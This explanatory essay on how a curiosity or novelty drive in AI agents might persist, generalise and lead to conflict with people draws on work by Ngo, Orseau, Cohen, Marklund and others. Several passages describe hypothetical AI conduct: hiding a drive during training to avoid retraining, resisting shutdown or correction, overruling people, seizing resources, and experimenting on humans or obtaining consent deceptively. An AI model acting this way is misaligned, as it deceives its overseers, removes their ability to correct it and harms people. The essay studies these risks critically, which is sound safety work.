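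The chess comparison works best for mistakes that an agent can see afterwards. Nothing on a chessboard is hidden, and a player who carelessly loses the queen soon suffers for it. But an AI that never looks behind a door may never discover what it missed. To estimate how often such doors hide something useful, it needs a record of doors that somebody has opened. This supports the first commenter's view that the drive matters most early on. Sorg and colleagues' results support it too, since simulated birds that could see the worm and plan far enough ahead gained nothing from a novelty drive.

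The commenter who proposed switching curiosity off was thinking of a curiosity bonus, which is easier to remove than a learned drive. The commenter's argument also concerns only what the AI could do without the drive, and an AI that could manage without curiosity might still not want to lose it.

### Would the agent choose to replace it?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation of the value of information, given the opportunity. They consider it likely, though not guaranteed, that many different kinds of mind would end up with this calculation. An agent with limited resources can usually get more of whatever it wants by wasting less, so their argument doesn't assume that AIs value efficiency for its own sake.

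But what counts as waste depends on what the agent wants. Suppose a coding agent that keeps its drive would succeed on 97 per cent of its tasks and encounter novelty of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it replaced the drive, it would succeed on 98 per cent and encounter novelty of 0.3. An agent that cares only about its tasks should replace the drive. One that also gives novelty a weight of 0.02 would keep it, because 0.97 + 0.02 · 0.9 = 0.988 is higher than 0.98 + 0.02 · 0.3 = 0.986. It would replace the drive only if the weight were below about 0.017.

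The second agent could improve on both options by replacing its crude attraction to unfamiliar things with calculation. It could work out which information would help with its tasks, and where to find the most novelty while interfering as little as possible with those tasks. It would still value novelty and would be better at getting it.

Yudkowsky and Soares provide a good argument that the drive would survive, although they use it to show that an AI without curiosity wouldn't want to acquire any. They imagine an alien offering you a pill that would make you care about tiny titanium cubes above all else. After taking it, you would beg not to change back. But that is no reason to take it, because you decide with your present values. They say an AI that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would see a curiosity pill the same way, or as we would see a drug that made opening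 car doors delightful.

By the same argument, an agent that values novelty would judge a pill for removing curiosity by its present values, and would count the lost novelty against it. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that a mind that didn't start with a preference for novelty wouldn't adopt one. In a footnote, they also limit the pressure to gather information efficiently to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to gather it in an emotional way. Their claim is therefore strong for an agent whose curiosity is a habit or a means to other goals. It gives little reason to expect an agent with curiosity as a terminal goal to abandon it, which is the case that matters for Ngo's argument.

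An agent that valued novelty might still have reasons not to pursue it yet. If it understood that developers retrain agents that get distracted, it could stay on task to keep its chance to explore later. The drive would then not reduce the agent's reward in training, so training would do little to remove it. The agent would need to understand its own situation well, so this is a possibility for very capable agents but not for agents in toy mazes.

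### Could another value absorb it?

An agent's values might also change without its deciding to drop any of them. Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo compares this with physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which begins with ordinary moral intuitions and recasts many of them as ways to increase welfare. The new value can conflict with things the agent used to care about, so Ngo sees systematization as a trade-off between simplicity and "conservatism", the tendency to preserve existing values.

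In one of Ngo's examples, an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources comes to value "gaining power over the world" instead. A drive for power can easily absorb curiosity, because knowledge, like tools and resources, increases what an agent can do. Curiosity would not absorb the other two values as easily. A liking for novelty might cover an interest in new tools or unusual conversations, but it wouldn't cover stockpiling, since another barrel of the same fuel isn't new.

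If the agent's drive for power completely absorbed its curiosity, it would no longer have a curiosity drive in the sense used here. It would study a new kind of battery but ignore a fossil that gave it no advantage. A more conservative agent might keep an interest in fossils as an exception, but this would make its values more complicated.

Ngo gives several reasons to expect some conservatism. Humans tend to systematise their moral views but rarely feel the need to do this with their taste in food, and curiosity may be more like a taste. He also expects early AGIs to be more conservative than humans, because brains are more limited in size and data and so have a greater need for simple values. Gradient descent also tends to preserve what a network has already learned, because it changes the network in small steps.

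However, a liking for novelty is vague, and Ngo argued in the comments that agents which want clear preferences across many situations have a reason to systematise. An agent that simply "likes new things" has no settled preference between the machine's news about an alarm and its display of random colours. More such cases would arise as the agent understood more, because a new maze is hardly new to an agent that can predict its way through any maze. The agent could change what it seeks by making its preference precise.

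Curiosity could also become narrower. Ngo describes an AI that values acquiring resources and then trains only in environments where money is the sole resource. Valuing only money would then earn just as much reward, and if that value is simpler, it might replace the broader one. An agent trained only on software might likewise become curious only about unfamiliar code. Ngo adds that if one broad value absorbs all but one of the others, the remaining value becomes disproportionately complex, and a bias towards simplicity may remove it. A drive that rarely affected the agent's actions would be likely to be left over in this way. If the drive guided useful exploration every day, training would keep strengthening it, which would make it harder to remove.

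One commenter on the essay questioned whether a preference for simplicity would ever be strong enough to override an agent's actual values, since the simplest set of values is an empty one. The commenter gave the example of an agent that cares about two people and works to improve the whole economy for their sake. The agent should keep treating the economy as a means, and would come to value it as an end only if it lost track of why it had started. Humans lose track in this way, but an ideal agent wouldn't. On this view, a curious AI might spend a long time gaining power and still want that power only to make discoveries.

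Ngo replied that a better understanding can change the original values instead of just adding a layer above them. Before Darwin, for example, people had a rough idea that organisms suited their surroundings, and evolutionary theory changed what that idea meant. Another commenter asked why an agent shouldn't follow whichever value felt stronger at the moment, as people often do. Someone else pointed out that chess experts add exceptions to their rules as they improve. If values develop like chess skill, a more capable agent's curiosity might become more selective and more complicated without becoming an instance of something simpler.

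The evidence for systematisation in AI was thin when Ngo wrote in 2023. The closest case he could find was grokking, in which a network that has long stopped improving on its training examples suddenly becomes much better at new ones, apparently because it has found a simpler solution. Grokking is a change in how a network solves a problem, so it is weak evidence about what an agent would do with its values. One commenter thought Ngo's account fitted a newly trained AI better than one that could modify itself, whose values might change in ways that depended on accidents of its design. Ngo allows that an AI might systematise its values deliberately, by reasoning about which new value best sums up its old ones and getting training to fix the conclusion in its weights.

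## What would a far more capable novelty-seeker do?

A coding agent with a mild liking for novelty might open a few unnecessary files before finishing a job. Suppose later versions of the agent keep that liking as a terminal goal and can also design instruments, run laboratories and build computers. In the 2022 version of the paper by Ngo and colleagues, Ngo argued that a very capable AI would use more resources, over larger areas and longer periods, to achieve such a goal more fully and with greater certainty.

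Ngo's examples included the goals of having more novel experiences and understanding the world. Neither goal refers to a particular place or time, so an AI that reasons about them in general terms can apply them almost anywhere. He wrote that "there's often no natural stopping point" for goals this abstract.

### Could curiosity have a limit?

Ngo considered an AI that wanted novel experiences, but not too many or too novel, and only up to a certain time. He saw little reason to expect an AI's goals to stay within such limits as it got smarter, especially since many researchers want their systems to generalise as far as possible. But researchers mainly want skills to generalise, and an agent that could map any ocean might still want to map only the harbour where it works.

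He also suggested in a footnote that training tends to remove short-term goals. An AI that wants as many resources as possible today will misbehave today, and its trainers will penalise it. By the same reasoning, an agent that must see something new in every session will keep leaving its task to look for it, whereas one that wants to understand the universe eventually can finish its work first. This favours long-term curiosity only if the agent understands how people train it and short-term curiosity disrupts its work enough for them to notice.

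Some drives can be satisfied only temporarily. If each discovery in a day is worth half as much to an agent as the one before, the day's total can never exceed twice the value of the first, and after ten discoveries the agent would give up almost nothing for another. But if its appetite returns every morning, the agent has a reason to keep running for as many mornings as possible, just as a person who has eaten enough today may still store food for the years ahead.

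A fixed target is safer. If an agent wants to see 100 new things and expects one attempt in ten to fail, 120 attempts give it more than a 99 per cent chance of success. With 130 attempts, the chance of falling short is tiny. The agent might still want a few more attempts to be more certain of success, but even a small penalty for each one would stop it.

One kind of curiosity, the drive to gain information, has a mathematical limit. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent whose initial uncertainty is finite has only a finite amount of information to gain. If it starts with 1,024 equally likely theories of how the world works, it can expect to gain at most 10 bits by finding out which is true, and then it has nothing left to learn about that question.

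How reassuring this is depends on what the agent is curious about. An agent that wants to know the basic laws of physics might eventually learn them all. One that wants to know what is in every room gains another bit of information from each locked room that is equally likely to be empty or full, and a galaxy contains a great many facts of this kind. The number of such facts is finite, but the agent could use up everything people need long before it learned them all. Ngo's claim is therefore stronger for curiosity about particular facts than about general laws.

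### What each kind of curiosity would lead to

The formulas that engineers use for curiosity produce similar behaviour in a small maze, but far more capable agents following different formulas would behave very differently from one another.

Surprise is the easiest to satisfy in a useless way. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain why by splitting the probability that an agent gives to an observation e:

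ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e).

Here ν is a possible world, w(ν) is how strongly the agent believes in it, and ν(e) is the probability of observation e in that world. The agent may fail to predict something because it doesn't know which world it is in, or because that world is random. An agent that values surprise gets a reward of −log₂ ξ(e) in either case, while one that values information gain is rewarded only when its beliefs about the world change.

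| Observation | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| First toss of a coin that has either two heads or two tails | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each later toss of that coin | 0 | 0 |
| Each toss of a coin the agent knows to be fair | 1 bit | 0 |
| Each new image of 1,000 random black or white dots | 1,000 bits | 0 |

A very capable surprise-seeker would probably stop doing science and build machines that generate noise. Over time, a screen of random dots would give it more surprise than any scientific discovery, and a screen with twice as many dots would give it twice as much. Even if it looked harmless while watching its screens, it would want bigger ones, more electricity and protection against anyone who might switch them off.

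An agent that counts visits would try to go everywhere. If it spends 10,000 steps in one place, the bonus β/√N adds up to about 199β. If it divides the same steps equally among 100 places, it earns about 1,860β, and with 200 places about 2,550β. The agent therefore gains from having more time, visiting more places, and creating new ones, for example by rearranging a room's furniture so that the room counts as new. A powerful agent of this kind might keep rearranging the world without wanting to understand it.

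A far more capable agent that sought information gain would run experiments, favouring those whose results best distinguish between its remaining theories. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) asked how an agent should act to learn about an unknown environment as quickly as possible, and derived an optimal method for a broad class of environments. An agent with this goal would resemble a brilliant scientist, but nothing in its objective would prevent it from experimenting on the people of a village.

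An agent rewarded for learning progress would keep looking for problems it can learn to solve. Reducing its error from 0.9 to 0.1 yields a total reward of 0.8, however many stages it takes, so each skill eventually stops producing reward. A capable agent would need a steady supply of new skills to learn, which it might get by inventing mathematics problems or games. It could do much of this inside its own computers. Erasing a skill to relearn it would bring no net reward, because the penalty for the rise in error would cancel the reward for reducing it again. If the formula rewarded improvement and ignored decline, the agent would have an incentive to forget and relearn forever.

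An agent driven by empowerment would gather options. If it can reliably bring about any one of 1,000 outcomes, it has about 10 bits of empowerment, and if it can bring about any one of a million, it has about 20. Human interference reduces its empowerment. An agent that can choose among four outcomes has two bits, but only about 0.45 if a person replaces its choice with a random outcome half the time. An empowerment-seeker that understood its surroundings would therefore have a direct reason to prevent people from overruling it. For the other four kinds of agent, control over people is only a means to something else.

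### Agents that want only knowledge

Researchers have defined ideal agents whose only goal is knowledge, and have proved some results about them. These agents are based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent reward-seeker. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, discards those that conflict with its experience, and plans perfectly with the rest. Nobody could build it, because no computer could do the calculations it requires.

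Laurent Orseau replaced AIXI's reward with knowledge. In the 2011 version of his agent, the value of a history h is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total weight of the worlds still consistent with h. The agent tries to make this weight as small as possible by some future time by ruling out as many worlds as it can. Suppose four worlds are equally likely. An experiment that separates them into two pairs always leaves a weight of 0.5. An experiment that tests for a single world leaves 0.25 a quarter of the time and 0.75 otherwise, which averages 0.625, so the agent prefers the even split.

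Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved that the knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of planning horizons, meaning that it eventually does as well, by its own standard, as anything could from the position it has reached. AIXI has no such guarantee for reward, because it may stop exploring too early. Orseau explained the difference in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. A reward-seeker has to give up some reward to explore, but a knowledge-seeker never faces that choice because exploring is its goal.

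The proof covers only worlds without randomness. Orseau admitted in the interview that in a random world, the 2011 agent might stare at a badly tuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the same weakness in a closely related agent that seeks unpredictable observations. However, it also reports that this agent and one that seeks information gain are both strongly asymptotically optimal when the world is computable and has no randomness.

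Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed the problem by defining knowledge as information gain. They proved that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because it gives no value to a place where it can't learn anything. An agent whose only goal was to predict well might jump into a trap where it always saw the same thing, since it could then predict perfectly.

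These results describe what an agent driven purely by information gain would want if it had unlimited computing power and considered the true world possible from the start. A trained network has limited computing power and probably a less pure drive. The results also don't establish whether the agent would be safe. The agent's value depends only on which worlds it has ruled out, so what happens to people along the way doesn't affect it.

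### Would it deceive its own senses?

A powerful agent might satisfy its curiosity by feeding itself fake discoveries. Ring and Orseau (2011) examined this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* using an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite all its observations before they reach it. They compared four ideal agents that already had good reason to believe the box existed.

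The reward-seeker programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it could earn an average of 0.5 without the box, it would start using the box by the time it was two-thirds sure that the box worked. An agent that wants to achieve a particular observation uses the box to show itself that observation. An agent that wants to predict correctly makes the box repeat something predictable, so it no longer observes the real world.

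The knowledge-seeker has little lasting reason to use the box. It already knows what it programmed the box to show, so watching the result rules out no further possible worlds, while it can still learn from the real one. Ring and Orseau conclude that it "will not consistently use" the box, which allows for occasional use. They describe most of their reasoning as arguments rather than proofs. Their agent is also the 2011 version, which noise can fool, so a box that generated true randomness might still hold its attention. Their first set-up also assumes that the agent can't lose its memory. A real AI that could erase its memories might be able to learn the same things again, though an agent that valued knowledge would count the erased knowledge as a loss.

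Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agents' code. The reward-seeker, with its box set to 1, now cared only about keeping its code intact. The knowledge-seeker also protected its code, because a damaged agent learns badly, but it stayed interested in the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau suggest that this makes the knowledge-seeker the best of the four designs for an artificial general intelligence.

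They were judging whether an agent would do what its designers specified. If the specification leaves out people's welfare, an agent that can't be distracted by fake discoveries may be more dangerous than one that can, because it has a reason to keep studying and changing the real world. It also has a reason to resist developers who want to retrain it.

### How thorough exploration can destroy the explorer

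Cohen and colleagues studied reward-seeking agents that explore enough to succeed in any world. More precisely, the agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in every world that a computer program could simulate, including random ones. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the true world never offers nearly maximal reward forever (their "No Heaven" assumption), such an agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself.

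The proof starts from the fact that such an agent can't permanently give up on any course of action while it can still try it. Suppose it pressed a button ten times and never again. Some possible world looks identical up to that point, but the eleventh press there brings maximal reward forever. The agent would never discover this, so it would fail to do well in that world, and the guarantee would be false.

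Some of the things a novelty-seeking agent tries may be fatal. If each try has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving is at most about 37 per cent after 100 tries and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Over unlimited time, it survives only if the dangerous action moves permanently out of its reach. Cohen and colleagues call this loss of access incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

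The theorem holds for any event, not just the agent's destruction. If the agent keeps getting chances to destroy a city, it will eventually do so or lose the ability to. This threatens people more than the agent, since the agent might back itself up.

An ordinary curious agent needn't explore this thoroughly. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee applies over infinite time and covers extremely strange worlds, whereas a curiosity drive might make the agent look only where it expects to learn something. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), does have the guarantee. It seeks reward but sometimes goes on expeditions to explore instead, and it is more likely to go the more it expects to learn. It explores less as there is less left to learn, but still enough for the theorem to apply.

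An agent that only weighs the risks can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with one action that always pays 0.5 and another that pays nothing until some unknown time, then pays 1 forever. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the second action will never pay. At the beginning, trying it once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 per cent sure that the action will never pay. Another try would then be worth less than 0.46, so the agent should never try again, even though it might be missing the larger reward.

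One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, although he worried about what he might be missing. An agent that wanted above all to settle such questions would have a reason to jump or to push someone else.

A safer alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a trusted mentor choose its actions. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more that way. Under a condition on how far ahead it looks, Mentee provably ends up performing at least as well as its mentor and almost stops needing help. But this relies on designers building the agent to defer, and an agent that acquired its curiosity by accident has no built-in reason to wait for a mentor.

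### Why it would compete with people

Nearly all of these agents would want energy, computers and materials, and would want to keep running. Ngo applied Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis to large-scale goals in general. An AI with such a goal would also benefit from stopping people who might interfere, for example by deceiving them or making itself impossible to shut down. Ngo was most concerned about AIs gaining technological power. A curious AI would be well placed to gain it, because the research that satisfied its curiosity could also produce better machines and weapons.

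A large telescope may need a mountain that people live on, and a computer the size of a city needs electricity that they use. Even if the AI disliked no one, it would come into conflict with people if it could learn more by using the mountain and the electricity than by leaving both alone, and nothing else it valued outweighed the difference.

Even a small amount of curiosity can matter in some environments. Marklund and colleagues studied reward functions that partly confuse a means with an end. Apart from changes of scale, such a function has the form

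r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V.

Here r is the reward the designers want, V measures how much future reward can be expected from a situation, and β is the degree of confusion. In their three-place example, the agent passes an unpleasant stepping stone to reach a large reward M, then has to wait a long time before it can try again. They proved that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the best policy under r̂ is to stay on the stepping stone forever if M is large enough and the wait long enough.

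Because of the wait, a slight mistake is enough to hold the agent on the stepping stone. If a full circuit takes about 10,000 steps, it earns only about M/10,000 per step, so an attraction worth M/5,000 per step will keep the agent there. Marklund and colleagues expect this problem wherever the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and an intermediate stage that predicts success is easy to repeat but earns little in itself.

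Scientific work often fits this description, since a team can study a disease for decades but cure it only once. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns credit each time a patient briefly resists a compulsion. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist may earn the most credit by repeating the easy exercises forever. A curious therapist would instead be tempted to keep the patients whose symptoms are still puzzling and neglect those whose treatment has become routine.

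They also cite an agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from human judgements. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned function rewarded the climb, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder instead of going on to the key. Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025) uses the same case to show students how an intermediate goal can trap an agent.

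Curiosity would probably not trap an agent on a ladder, since the top rung soon stops being new. In Marklund and colleagues' example, by contrast, the stepping stone is as attractive on the thousandth step as on the first. A curious agent gets stuck only if it can keep finding new things to study before it finishes the job. It soon runs out of them in a small maze but may never do so in the real world. Marklund and colleagues' theorem also applies only to their three-place example, and they say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. The theorem gives a reason to worry about weak drives in very capable agents, but it doesn't show how often the problem would occur.

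### Would it keep people because they are interesting?

When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in July 2023, he proposed building a "maximally curious" AI that wanted to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to favour humanity because a world with people is much more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because then somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

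Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed an early curiosity bonus in 1991, has argued that curious AIs would be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that created them, at least until they fully understood it. He expects these AIs to move into space, where most of the resources are.

A curious AI would have some reason to preserve humanity. People are hard to predict, and an AI that killed them would lose information it could never recover. An AI that doesn't yet know what questions it will want to ask has a reason to preserve whatever might answer them. Humanity also keeps producing new things to study, such as languages, music and scientific theories. And Earth contains only about three millionths of the solar system's mass, so an AI that could easily use the rest would give up very little by leaving Earth alone.

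Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and make half of humanity suffer so that it could compare the two. Scientists have sometimes raised colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but went back to other experiments once they knew.

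He also doubts that keeping human society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI could scan people's brains, destroy the originals and run simulations, using simplified ones that need less computation wherever they were good enough. After a thousand years of studying people, it might find intelligent lizards more interesting. Or it might decide that the hardest thing to predict about humans is how their fingerprints form, and grow a vast number of fingers in vats.

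In a footnote to *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares writes that keeping humans around is not the most effective way to satisfy a curiosity drive. This is the main weakness in Musk's argument. People would survive only if they were more interesting than anything else the AI could do with the same matter and energy. If humanity supplied 100 units of novelty a year and another use of Earth supplied 101, an AI that wanted only novelty would choose the other use. Earth is small compared with the rest of the solar system, so the AI would gain less, but that isn't a reason for it to refuse the gain.

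People's chances of holding the AI's interest also depend on its kind of curiosity. An agent that seeks surprise would get more of it from a screen of random dots than from any conversation. One that values information gain might study people for a long time, but the more it learned, the less there would be left to learn from them. People would perhaps have the best chance with an agent that seeks learning progress, if they kept inventing problems that were new to it and still within its reach, though a very capable AI could probably invent better ones for itself.

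Musk's argument may seem persuasive because human curiosity comes with other feelings. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of watching a raccoon fiddle with a sealed container in the rubbish, recognising its curiosity and feeling some kinship with it. They point out that this fondness depends on further machinery in the human brain, connected to our other drives and ideals. An AI could want to know everything about the raccoon without feeling any kinship.

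Alexander also objects that developers couldn't reliably produce the kind of curiosity Musk wants. Two AIs could both look like keen explorers in training and still want things Musk wouldn't. One might explore jungles and distant moons because it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system. If it became powerful enough, it might empty the solar system to be certain about all of it. The other might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated.

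The AI that empties the solar system does so because it wants to be certain. An AI that values information gain would have a reason to leave the planets in place for now, since an empty solar system would give it little more to discover. Developers who tried to build curiosity could choose which of these goals to aim for, though they couldn't be sure of getting it. They wouldn't have made that choice if curiosity arose by accident.

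### What if it also cared about people?

The more likely case is an agent that likes novelty but also has some version of the intended goal. Suppose it values N + w · C, where N is the novelty it expects over its lifetime and C is how well people fare, both on scales from 0 to 1. It will refuse to harm people for research if w times the harm exceeds the gain in novelty.

Suppose the AI can use only Earth's resources, and taking over farmland and power stations would raise N by 0.1 and lower C by 0.5. It will leave them alone if w is above 0.2. If it can later use the whole solar system, and novelty increases in proportion to the matter it controls, then taking Earth raises N by only about 0.000003. If that still lowered C by 0.5, a w of 0.00001 would be enough to protect people. So even slight care could protect people once the AI had plenty of other resources. The dangerous period is earlier,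 when the AI has only Earth's resources and taking them might also help it reach space sooner.

This calculation assumes that C measures what people want. If C counts only whether humans exist, a small group in a well-run enclosure might satisfy it. The AI could then study the enclosure and use the rest of Earth for research.

Developers might instead add a rule, such as never experimenting on people without their consent. Ngo doubted that such rules would hold as AIs became more capable, because the AIs would find ways around them that nobody had thought to forbid. He compared this to an adult who persuades a child to eat something poisonous. A curious AI could similarly obtain consent by describing an experiment accurately but leaving out whatever would make people refuse. He was also pessimistic about giving an AI the goal of promoting human wellbeing without also requiring it to obey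 people. If its idea of wellbeing were mistaken, it would have no reason to let people correct it.

Van Roy suggests that an AI should remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning about it. In his example, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and the genie should check whether he means his food too before granting the wish. An AI that cared about people would ask because the answer affects what it should do. Curiosity could give it another reason to ask, but it could also distort its choice of questions. The king's answer about food is easy to predict, so a genie that mainly wanted to learn something new might skip that question and ask about his dreams instead.

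Alexander would rather developers build an AI that follows orders before they build a curious one. If Musk told an obedient AI to be as curious as possible and it started dissecting people, he could tell it to stop. The same order would work on an AI with its own curiosity drive only if it valued obedience more than what it expected to learn by continuing.
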